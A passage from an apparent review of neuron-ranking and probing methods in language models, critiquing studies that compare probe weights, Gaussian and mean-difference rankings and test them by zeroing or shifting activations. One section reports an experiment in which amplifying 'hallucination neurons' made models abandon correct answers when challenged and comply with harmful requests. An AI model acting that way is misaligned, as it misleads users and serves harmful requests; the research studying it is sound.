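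Memorisation helps most with part of speech, because many of the labels cover small, fixed sets of words such as pronouns and determiners. A probe that memorises the label of "the" will label it correctly nearly every time. Most of the part-of-speech configurations followed the second pattern, in which the Gaussian probe performed better even with bad rankings. Antverg and Belinkov had already removed labels with fewer than 100 distinct words to make memorisation harder.

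They treat memorisation as something a probe can do without necessarily improving its ranking, but it could also make the ranking worse. Greedy selection keeps whichever neuron most improves the probe's predictions on held-out words. If many of those words also appear in the training data, it may keep a neuron because it helps the probe recognise them. Held-out data only guards against this if its words, not just its sentences, differ from those in the training data.

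### Which kind of robustness?

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that performance-based selection is more robust than ranking by weights. The results support this if "robust" means reliably finding a small, predictive set of neurons, and they do so even when the scoring uses a linear probe.

The weight-based ranking is more robust, if robustness means working on many kinds of data. Antverg and Belinkov found that the linear probe behaved similarly across configurations, whereas the Gaussian probe failed badly on some of them. A method that selects neurons by a probe's performance will work poorly wherever the probe does. But the Gaussian assumption causes this problem, so another classifier might avoid it.

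A third sense is that a method should find many of the same neurons when it looks for the same property in different languages. Here the Gaussian ranking did worst of the three, with almost no overlap between languages. Antverg and Belinkov say this may be a weakness, but redundancy could also cause the low overlap. Greedy selection takes only one or two neurons from a group of near-copies, so it might take one in Spanish and another in French, and both sets would predict grammatical number equally well. Mean-difference ranking would list the whole group in both languages. The low overlap therefore makes the Gaussian ranking a poor guide to which neurons two languages share, but doesn't show that the neurons it picks are uninformative.

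These comparisons do not test the three sensitivities that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues attributed to weights. To test them, a researcher would have to vary the scale of the activations, the penalty and the training sample, and measure how much each ranking changed. Antverg and Belinkov kept the penalty at the settings from earlier work.

### Scoring methods by how much they agree

Fan and colleagues proposed scoring each ranking method by how well its top neurons agree with those of other methods, on the theory that a neuron found by several methods is more likely to be informative. They objected to judging rankings by a classifier's accuracy, because a classifier can learn a task well even from badly chosen neurons and may favour rankings that come from similar classifiers. They also could not check the rankings against the true list of neurons for a property, because nobody knows it.

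The comparison covered six methods. Three rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe, with an L1, an L2 or an elastic-net penalty. The others are the Gaussian ranking, the mean-difference ranking, and a threshold method that Mu and Andreas developed for image networks. The threshold method marks the words on which a neuron's activation is unusually high. It then divides the number of marked words that have the property by the number of words that are marked, have the property, or both. The networks were BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, and the properties were 33 tags for parts of speech, meanings and phrases. For each tag, the probes were trained on equal numbers of words with and without it.

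The main agreement score is the average Jaccard index between one method's top neurons and those of each other method, for the top 10, 30 and 50. A second score gives more weight to neurons near the top. It merges the other methods' lists into one, giving neurons more points for higher places, and compares the result with the method's own list. The next table shows both scores for parts of speech in BERT. For four of the methods and a random baseline, it also gives the accuracy of an unregularised linear classifier that Fan and colleagues trained on each one's top neurons.

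| Method | Agreement | Agreement, weighted by rank | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 | 92% | 96% |
| Elastic-net weights | 0.258 | 0.514 | – | – |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 0.473 | 93% | 96% |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 0.362 | 95% | 98% |
| Threshold method | 0.156 | 0.365 | 91% | 95% |
| Gaussian ranking | 0.086 | 0.169 | – | – |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 | 81% | 92% |

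Each method's ranking agrees with the others much more than a random selection of neurons does, though the margin is smallest for the Gaussian ranking. Fan and colleagues conclude that mean-difference ranking is the most consistent method and that the Gaussian ranking needs further investigation.

### Do the methods share "over 60%" of their neurons?

Fan and colleagues state in their abstract that neuron-ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, which seems inconsistent with an agreement score of at most 0.269. Part of the difference arises because the score is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the size of the combined list rather than the length of one list. For two lists of equal length, an index of 0.269 means they share about 42% of their neurons.

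The rest of the gap comes from the choice of methods. The claim of over 60% is accurate only for the two pairs of methods, out of 15, that agree most. In BERT, the mean-difference and elastic-net rankings shared up to 66% of their top neurons, and the elastic-net and L1 rankings up to 64%. The next highest pair, mean difference and L1, reached 55%. The L2 ranking never shared more than 29% with any other ranking, and the threshold and mean-difference rankings never shared more than 30% with each other. Averaged over all six methods, the agreement score is about 0.20, which corresponds to a third of the neurons in common.

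### Does agreement show that a ranking is right?

Three of the six methods rank neurons by probe weights, so they are likely to raise one another's scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could act as a "lobby" and distort the scores. They checked for this by changing which methods voted. The next table gives some of the rank-weighted scores for the top two methods.

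| Methods voting | Mean difference | Elastic-net weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 weights only | 0.449 | 0.516 |
| L2 weights only | 0.270 | 0.240 |
| Threshold method only | 0.274 | 0.216 |
| Gaussian ranking only | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| All four | 0.368 | 0.342 |

The elastic net clearly beats mean difference only when the sole voter is the L1 ranking, a closely related method. When the threshold and Gaussian methods vote together, mean difference wins by 0.233 to 0.177, so its first place doesn't depend on the methods that use weights.

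Fan and colleagues were struck that mean-difference ranking, which uses no probe, picked many of the same neurons as the L1 and elastic-net probes. Some of this agreement is mathematically inevitable. When a probe's weights are all zero and the two labels are equally common, it predicts a probability of 50% for every word. The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to a neuron's weight is then a quarter of that neuron's mean difference. An L1 penalty keeps every weight at zero while λ₁ is larger than all of these slopes. As the penalty weakens, the first neuron to get a nonzero weight is therefore the one with the largest mean difference, which is also first in the mean-difference ranking. The same is true of the elastic net if its L1 term is strong enough, because the L2 term doesn't change the slopes when the weights are zero.

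Fan and colleagues set every penalty's strength to 0.01. In Dalvi and colleagues' grid search on a different network, an L1 penalty of that strength roughly halved accuracy, while an equally strong L2 penalty lowered it by less than three points. If the strengths are comparable, the L1 and elastic-net probes were heavily penalised and the L2 probe was not. The heavy penalties would have pushed the L1 and elastic-net rankings towards mean differences, which would explain why the first three methods in the table agree with one another but not with the L2 ranking.

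The L2 ranking is also the clearest evidence against using agreement as a sign of correctness. It had the third-lowest agreement score of the six methods, and the second-lowest when weighted by rank, but the highest accuracy of the four for which Fan and colleagues report accuracy. They argue that a linear classifier favours rankings from linear probes. But the L1 ranking also comes from a linear probe, and it was at most one percentage point more accurate than mean difference, while the L2 ranking was two or three points more accurate. The bias they describe doesn't explain why the L2 ranking was more accurate than the L1 ranking.

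Methods can also agree because they have the same limitation. Mean-difference ranking and the threshold method both score each neuron alone, so neither can find a neuron that only cancels noise in others. In the 20-neuron example, both would choose the ten near-copies, only two of which are among the best ten neurons. A method that found the best ten would therefore get a low agreement score, which may partly explain the Gaussian ranking's low scores.

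Scale may also contribute to the agreement, because mean-difference ranking and a strongly penalised probe both favour neurons with large activations, and Fan and colleagues don't describe standardising the activations. They tested a variant of mean-difference ranking that divides each neuron's difference by the range of its activations on words with the tag. In BERT, the variant's rank-weighted scores were lower than the original's: 0.476 against 0.550 in layer 6, and 0.402 against 0.515 in layer 12. Some of the original's agreement may therefore come from a shared preference for large activations. But one extreme value can make the range much larger, so the variant may score lower just because it is noisier.

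Agreement measures how typical a ranking is among the methods compared. It helps identify a method whose ranking looks like random noise, but the L2 results show that it can be a poor guide to which ranking predicts best.

### The last layer

Fan and colleagues' comparison also contains some indirect evidence about collinearity. They found that the L1 and elastic-net rankings agreed less with the other methods in a network's last layer. The next table compares the rank-weighted scores in layers 6 and 12, again for parts of speech.

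| Method | BERT, layers 6 and 12 | RoBERTa, layers 6 and 12 | XLM-R, layers 6 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net weights | 0.544, 0.391 | 0.495, 0.380 | 0.531, 0.373 |
| L1 weights | 0.545, 0.395 | 0.453, 0.350 | 0.471, 0.267 |
| L2 weights | 0.405, 0.360 | 0.491, 0.510 | 0.446, 0.455 |
| Mean difference | 0.550, 0.515 | 0.589, 0.580 | 0.590, 0.497 |

Their explanation is that neurons in the last layer are highly correlated, especially in RoBERTa and XLM-R. L1 tends to keep only one neuron from a correlated group, while L2 keeps the whole group, so L1's choice may not match those of other methods. Mean-difference ranking doesn't account for correlations, which would explain why its scores fell less.

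The collinearity objection predicts this result, but Fan and colleagues inferred the correlations from the rankings instead of measuring them. Differences in activation scale could produce a similar result. Earlier work had found that activation variance changes sharply in the last layer of some networks, and a fixed penalty of 0.01 affects neurons with small activations more than those with large ones. Standardising the activations and repeating the comparison would help separate the two explanations.

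### More recent comparisons

Gurnee and colleagues dealt with the confound by training the same kind of logistic regression on the neurons each method selected. They recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for testing a wide range of set sizes, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee is needed. In their experiments, mean difference was slightly better than L1 weights for choosing one neuron and slightly worse for choosing eight.

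Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found the opposite order. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar that let them control voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and how strongly these properties were correlated. They compared the same two selection methods on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and measured the correlation between each probe's output and the true label. L1 weights did better for the smallest sets of neurons, and mean difference generally overtook them once the sets reached five to ten neurons.

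The two studies used different data, models and measures of success, and any of these differences could explain the reversal, as could the strength of the penalty. If an L1 probe gives only six neurons a non-zero weight, its weights give no basis for choosing a seventh, whereas mean difference can still rank the remaining neurons. Neither method is reliably better for small sets, and a comparison at a single size could favour either.

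Agreement between methods can be much lower than Fan and colleagues found. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish text written by language models from text written by people. It compared L1 selection with a ranking by each neuron's AUC, which is the chance that the neuron's activation is higher on a random text of one kind than on a random text of the other. The AUC method kept neurons that passed a significance test and had an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3. The Jaccard index between the two sets of neurons was only 0.05 to 0.19.

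The design makes low overlap likely. An AUC cutoff keeps every near-copy of a good neuron, while L1 tends to keep only one. The sets can also differ in size, and if one has 50 neurons and the other 500, the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.1. But size doesn't fully explain the low overlap, because the two methods selected almost the same number of neurons for text generated by GPT-2.

Mean difference has become a common way to select neurons in larger models, often without a comparison against alternatives. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used it on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models for 113 classification tasks. For each task, it selected between 1 and 32 neurons with the largest mean differences and trained an L1-penalised probe on them. It used the same procedure for features from learned dictionaries, which include sparse autoencoders. This keeps the comparison consistent, but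 selecting by mean difference may exclude a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* compares eight selection methods over a million prompts. It judges them by how the network's predictions change when only the selected neurons stay active, or when those neurons are removed, rather than by how well a probe predicts a label.

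## Whether the network uses the neurons that a ranking selects

A neuron can carry information about a property without affecting anything the network does. Suppose two neurons in one layer both have an activation of 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The later layers choose a plural verb whenever neuron 1 is positive, and they don't use neuron 2. A probe can predict number perfectly from either neuron, but only reversing the sign of neuron 1 changes the verb.

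Now suppose the later layers use neuron 2 instead. The activations in the probed layer don't change, so neither does the probing dataset, and a probe trained on it will have the same weights and the same accuracy on any set of neurons. Any ranking that uses only activations and labels will therefore be the same for both networks, whether it relies on weights, predictive performance or mean differences.

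Unused information may be common, because what an early layer adds to the residual stream can stay there after the last layer that uses it. To find out which neurons the network uses, researchers have to change activations while the network is running and see how the output changes.

### Zeroing and shifting

The simplest intervention sets the selected activations to zero and lets the later layers run as usual. But if a neuron averages 4 for singular nouns and 5 for plural ones, zero may be far outside its normal range, and any damage may come from that rather than from the loss of information about grammatical number. Zeroing also gives the network no information about the other label, so it is a poor test of whether changing a neuron can turn a singular into a plural.

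Antverg and Belinkov therefore also tried shifting the activations towards another label's average:

new hⱼ = hⱼ + αⱼ (q(z′)ⱼ − q(z)ⱼ)

Here z is the word's current label, z′ is the target label, and q(z) is the average activation vector for label z. The coefficient αⱼ falls with the neuron's rank on a logarithmic scale, from β for the top neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. Neurons outside the top k keep their activations.

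With a coefficient of 1, a singular noun's activation of 4 becomes 5, the plural average. Antverg and Belinkov set β to 8, which would raise the activation to 12 if this were the top neuron. They had tried values from 1 to 12 on separate data, where low values seldom changed the attribute and high ones caused more unrelated errors. A shift of this size can also produce abnormal activations, depending on how much the neuron normally varies.

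### Zeroing neurons in a translation network

Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons in their English–French translation network in the order given by the part-of-speech probe. They measured the damage with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

They compared this ranking with one from a method that needs no labels. The method involves training several networks for the same task, with different data and starting weights, and scoring each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other networks. It relies on the assumption that separately trained networks will develop similar neurons for whatever the task requires.

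In the translation networks, zeroing the top 50 of 2,000 neurons by cross-network correlation lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, whereas zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. In the English–French network, zeroing neurons in the order given by the part-of-speech probe harmed translation less than zeroing them from the top of the correlation ranking, but more than zeroing them from the bottom. Using the semantic-tag probe's order was slightly more harmful than using the part-of-speech probe's.

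This result is unsurprising, since translation depends on much more than parts of speech. It doesn't show that the network uses the part-of-speech neurons to represent parts of speech, because BLEU can fall for other reasons. Dalvi and colleagues also don't report the effect of zeroing neurons at random or in reverse part-of-speech order, so the probe's top-ranked neurons may be no more important to translation than average ones.

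Two other findings are more favourable to the probe's weights. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict a word's position in the sentence, its top neurons were also among the top neurons by cross-network correlation. They also mention preliminary experiments in which they manipulated verb-tense neurons to control whether a translation was in the present or past tense, citing Bau and colleagues for details. This change in tense is much more specific evidence than a fall in BLEU.

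### Changing one attribute and keeping the word

Antverg and Belinkov built this kind of specificity into their measure. They ran sentences through multilingual BERT up to layer 2, 7 or 12, changed the selected neurons for every word that had the attribute, and let the rest of the network predict the words. Their measure was the share of all predictions that kept the word's lemma (its dictionary form) but changed the attribute.

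When the attribute is tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts. Changing it to "prepared" doesn't count because the lemma has changed, and changing it to "make" doesn't because the tense hasn't. Antverg and Belinkov used spaCy, a language-processing library, to identify the lemma and attribute of each predicted word, which limited the experiments to English, Spanish and French.

In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors appeared, few of the wrong predictions kept the lemma. With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, the network mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The rankings performed similarly, and a reversed ranking sometimes did better than the original.

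Shifting worked much better than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons by mean difference changed the gender and kept the lemma in 37% of predictions. Zeroing the same neurons did so in 0% of predictions and raised the error rate to only 1%. Zeroing alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the network doesn't use these neurons for gender.

The next table gives some of the results for shifting. Each percentage is the share of lemma-preserving changes at the point where shifting more neurons stopped raising that share appreciably. The number of shifted neurons is in brackets.

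| Network, attribute and layer | Weight-based ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Multilingual BERT, English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Multilingual BERT, French number, layer 12 | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| XLM-R, Spanish gender, layer 2 | 36% (60) | 17% (70) | 36% (20) |
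| XLM-R, English tense, layer 7 | 34% (50) | 5% (50) | 9% (60) |
| XLM-R, French number, layer 2 | 14% (110) | 6% (100) | 24% (50) |

Each network had 24 cases, from eight pairs of language and attribute in each of three layers. In multilingual BERT, mean difference had the highest share in 19 cases and weights in the other five. The results were closer in XLM-R, with mean difference ahead in 11 cases, weights ahead in eight, and the two tied in five. To decide between the two, Antverg and Belinkov then tested three single-language models, in which mean difference came first in 13 cases, weights in seven and the Gaussian ranking in two.

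Mean difference was the weakest of the three rankings in most of the probing tests, so a ranking can be worse for prediction but better for intervention. Mean difference was also less specific. In the Spanish gender example, the error rate was 49%, including about 12% of all predictions that were wrong in some other way.

### Does the shift favour mean differences?

Each neuron's shift depends on its mean difference, which gives the mean-difference ranking an advantage. With two labels, this ranking selects the neurons that the formula shifts most, and it gives the largest coefficients to those with the largest differences. No other ranking can produce a larger total change with the same number of neurons, so its better results may come partly from the size of that change.

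The formula can't test neurons that only cancel noise. In the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.9, neuron 2 had a weight of −4.74 but the same average for both labels, so the formula would shift it by zero. The weight-based ranking would give a place to a neuron that the formula leaves unchanged, even if the network used that neuron as heavily as the probe did. The Gaussian ranking has the same problem with neurons whose variance, but not average, differs between labels.

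The comparison with reversed rankings is also less informative than it looks. Antverg and Belinkov found that shifting neurons from the bottom of a ranking had no effect on the output. For the mean-difference ranking, the shift hardly changes the bottom neurons' activations, so the output would stay the same whether or not the network used them.

Performance-based selection is also at a disadvantage because it can leave out redundant neurons, which an intervention has to include. Suppose the later layers use the average of ten nearly identical neurons. Greedy selection might take only two of them, because the others add little to prediction. Shifting those two moves the average only a fifth as far as shifting all ten would, because the other eight still indicate the original label.

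Antverg and Belinkov instead see the Gaussian ranking's poor results as further evidence that its success in probing may come from the quality of its classifier, particularly its ability to memorise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian ranking also selected better sets of ten neurons when a linear probe scored them.

The results are still the best evidence for selecting neurons by weight rather than by performance. The weight-based ranking produced more lemma-preserving changes than the Gaussian one in 20 of 24 cases in multilingual BERT, all 24 in XLM-R and 15 of 24 in the single-language models. Some of this lead may come from the design of the shift, because the top neurons by weight usually overlapped more with the top neurons by mean difference than the top Gaussian neurons did. But this overlap can't explain why the weight-based ranking also beat the mean-difference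 ranking in some cases, including every layer of all three networks tested on English tense.

The test covers a narrow kind of use. Antverg and Belinkov didn't mask any words, so the network only had to reproduce words it could see. An intervention that turns "sleeps" into "slept" shows that the network uses the neurons to produce that word, but not whether it would use them for other purposes, such as making a neighbouring verb agree with its subject.

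A fairer comparison would copy the selected activations from a matching word with the other label, such as the feminine form of the same adjective. Each neuron would then have a value that occurs in real text, and a neuron that cancels noise could change along with the others.

### Hallucination neurons in large language models

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used sparse probes to look for neurons associated with hallucination (plausible but false answers) in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, then intervened on the neurons the probes selected. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly.

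Gao and colleagues trained the probe on the size of each feed-forward neuron's contribution to the layer's output, relative to the size of the whole output, rather than on raw activations. This avoids one of the problems with units, because halving a neuron's activations and doubling its outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. But some neurons still make much larger contributions than others, and the researchers don't describe standardising the contributions, so an L1 penalty would tend to favour those neurons.

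They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and selected the neurons with positive weights. These were at most 0.035% of a model's neurons, and Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of them. On new trivia questions, probes using these neurons were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate than probes using the same number of random neurons.

Gao and colleagues intervened by multiplying the selected neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model generated text. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons control a general tendency to comply.

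They used random neurons as a control for prediction but report none for the interventions, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to the selected neurons. They chose the penalty strength that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's trivia performance with the selected neurons suppressed, so the penalty also depended partly on an intervention. Choosing it this way helps protect the model's general ability, but they don't report whether another penalty or another sample of questions would have selected the same neurons.

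*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) shows why random controls matter. It chose units by attribution (an estimate of each unit's effect on the output) instead of probe weights, and compared each intervention with interventions on five random sets of units, matched in layers and number of units. In several settings, the selected units prevented repetition better than all five random sets. In one model, intervening on the selected units left only one loop in 48 generations, but four of the five random sets did at least as well.

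### Are the selected neurons stable?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection on five models and six subject areas, including law, finance and code. They retrained each probe with five random seeds and compared the selected neurons. The average Jaccard index was 0.467, which means that two runs shared about 64% of their neurons if they selected equal numbers.

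Vaddi and Vaddi take the 64% overlap between seeds as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The overlap is far above chance, since there were hundreds of thousands of neurons to select from. But if the seed changed only the training procedure, an overlap this far below 100% suggests that the probes hadn't converged.

The probes also transferred poorly between subjects, with an average AUC of 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects, where 0.5 is chance. The tasks ranged from answering trivia questions to judging the sentiment of financial news, so a "hallucination" in one task may have little in common with one in another. Vaddi and Vaddi tested only prediction and did not intervene on the neurons.

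In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of the neuron selection and the effect of intervening on the selected neurons. They adapted Gao and colleagues' method to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, using questions from three datasets. For Gemma, they retrained the probe on five bootstrap samples, looked for unselected neurons that correlated strongly with the selected ones, and compared the L1 selection with the same number of top neurons from an L2 probe.

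| Questions | Selected neurons | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Average Jaccard index between bootstrap samples | Also selected by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Most of the selected neurons have close substitutes, and changing the penalty replaces nearly all of the selected neurons, as the collinearity and regularisation objections predict. A shared response to hallucination is unlikely to explain why the neurons and their substitutes are so highly correlated. Two otherwise independent neurons would each need an AUC of about 0.98 on their own to reach a correlation of 0.7, and none of the full probes in the main experiments scored that high.

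Different neurons also supported similar predictions. The BioASQ and NQ-Open selections had no neurons in common, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ questions. Information about likely errors therefore seems to be available in many parts of the network, which makes it harder to tell from a probe which neurons the model uses.

Cavus and colleagues set the selected activations to zero or doubled them, and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. Their control was an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

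| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues found that zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Intervening on random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points and raised MedGemma's by 1.8, which is twice the size of MedGemma's drop. This control casts doubt on their conclusion that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones. Zeroing the selected neurons had a statistically significant effect in both models, but the test compared it with no change, not with intervening on random neurons.

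The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If the neurons promoted hallucination, suppressing them should have made answers more accurate, but accuracy fell, possibly because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that predicted correct answers. Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Cavus and colleagues also didn't check whether the intervention harmed the model's general ability.

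They propose a stricter control, intervening on unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but they haven't yet run it. If those neurons had the same effect on the model's answers, the L1 probe would have picked one of several interchangeable sets. If their effect were clearly smaller, the selected neurons would have a role in the model that their correlations with other neurons couldn't explain.
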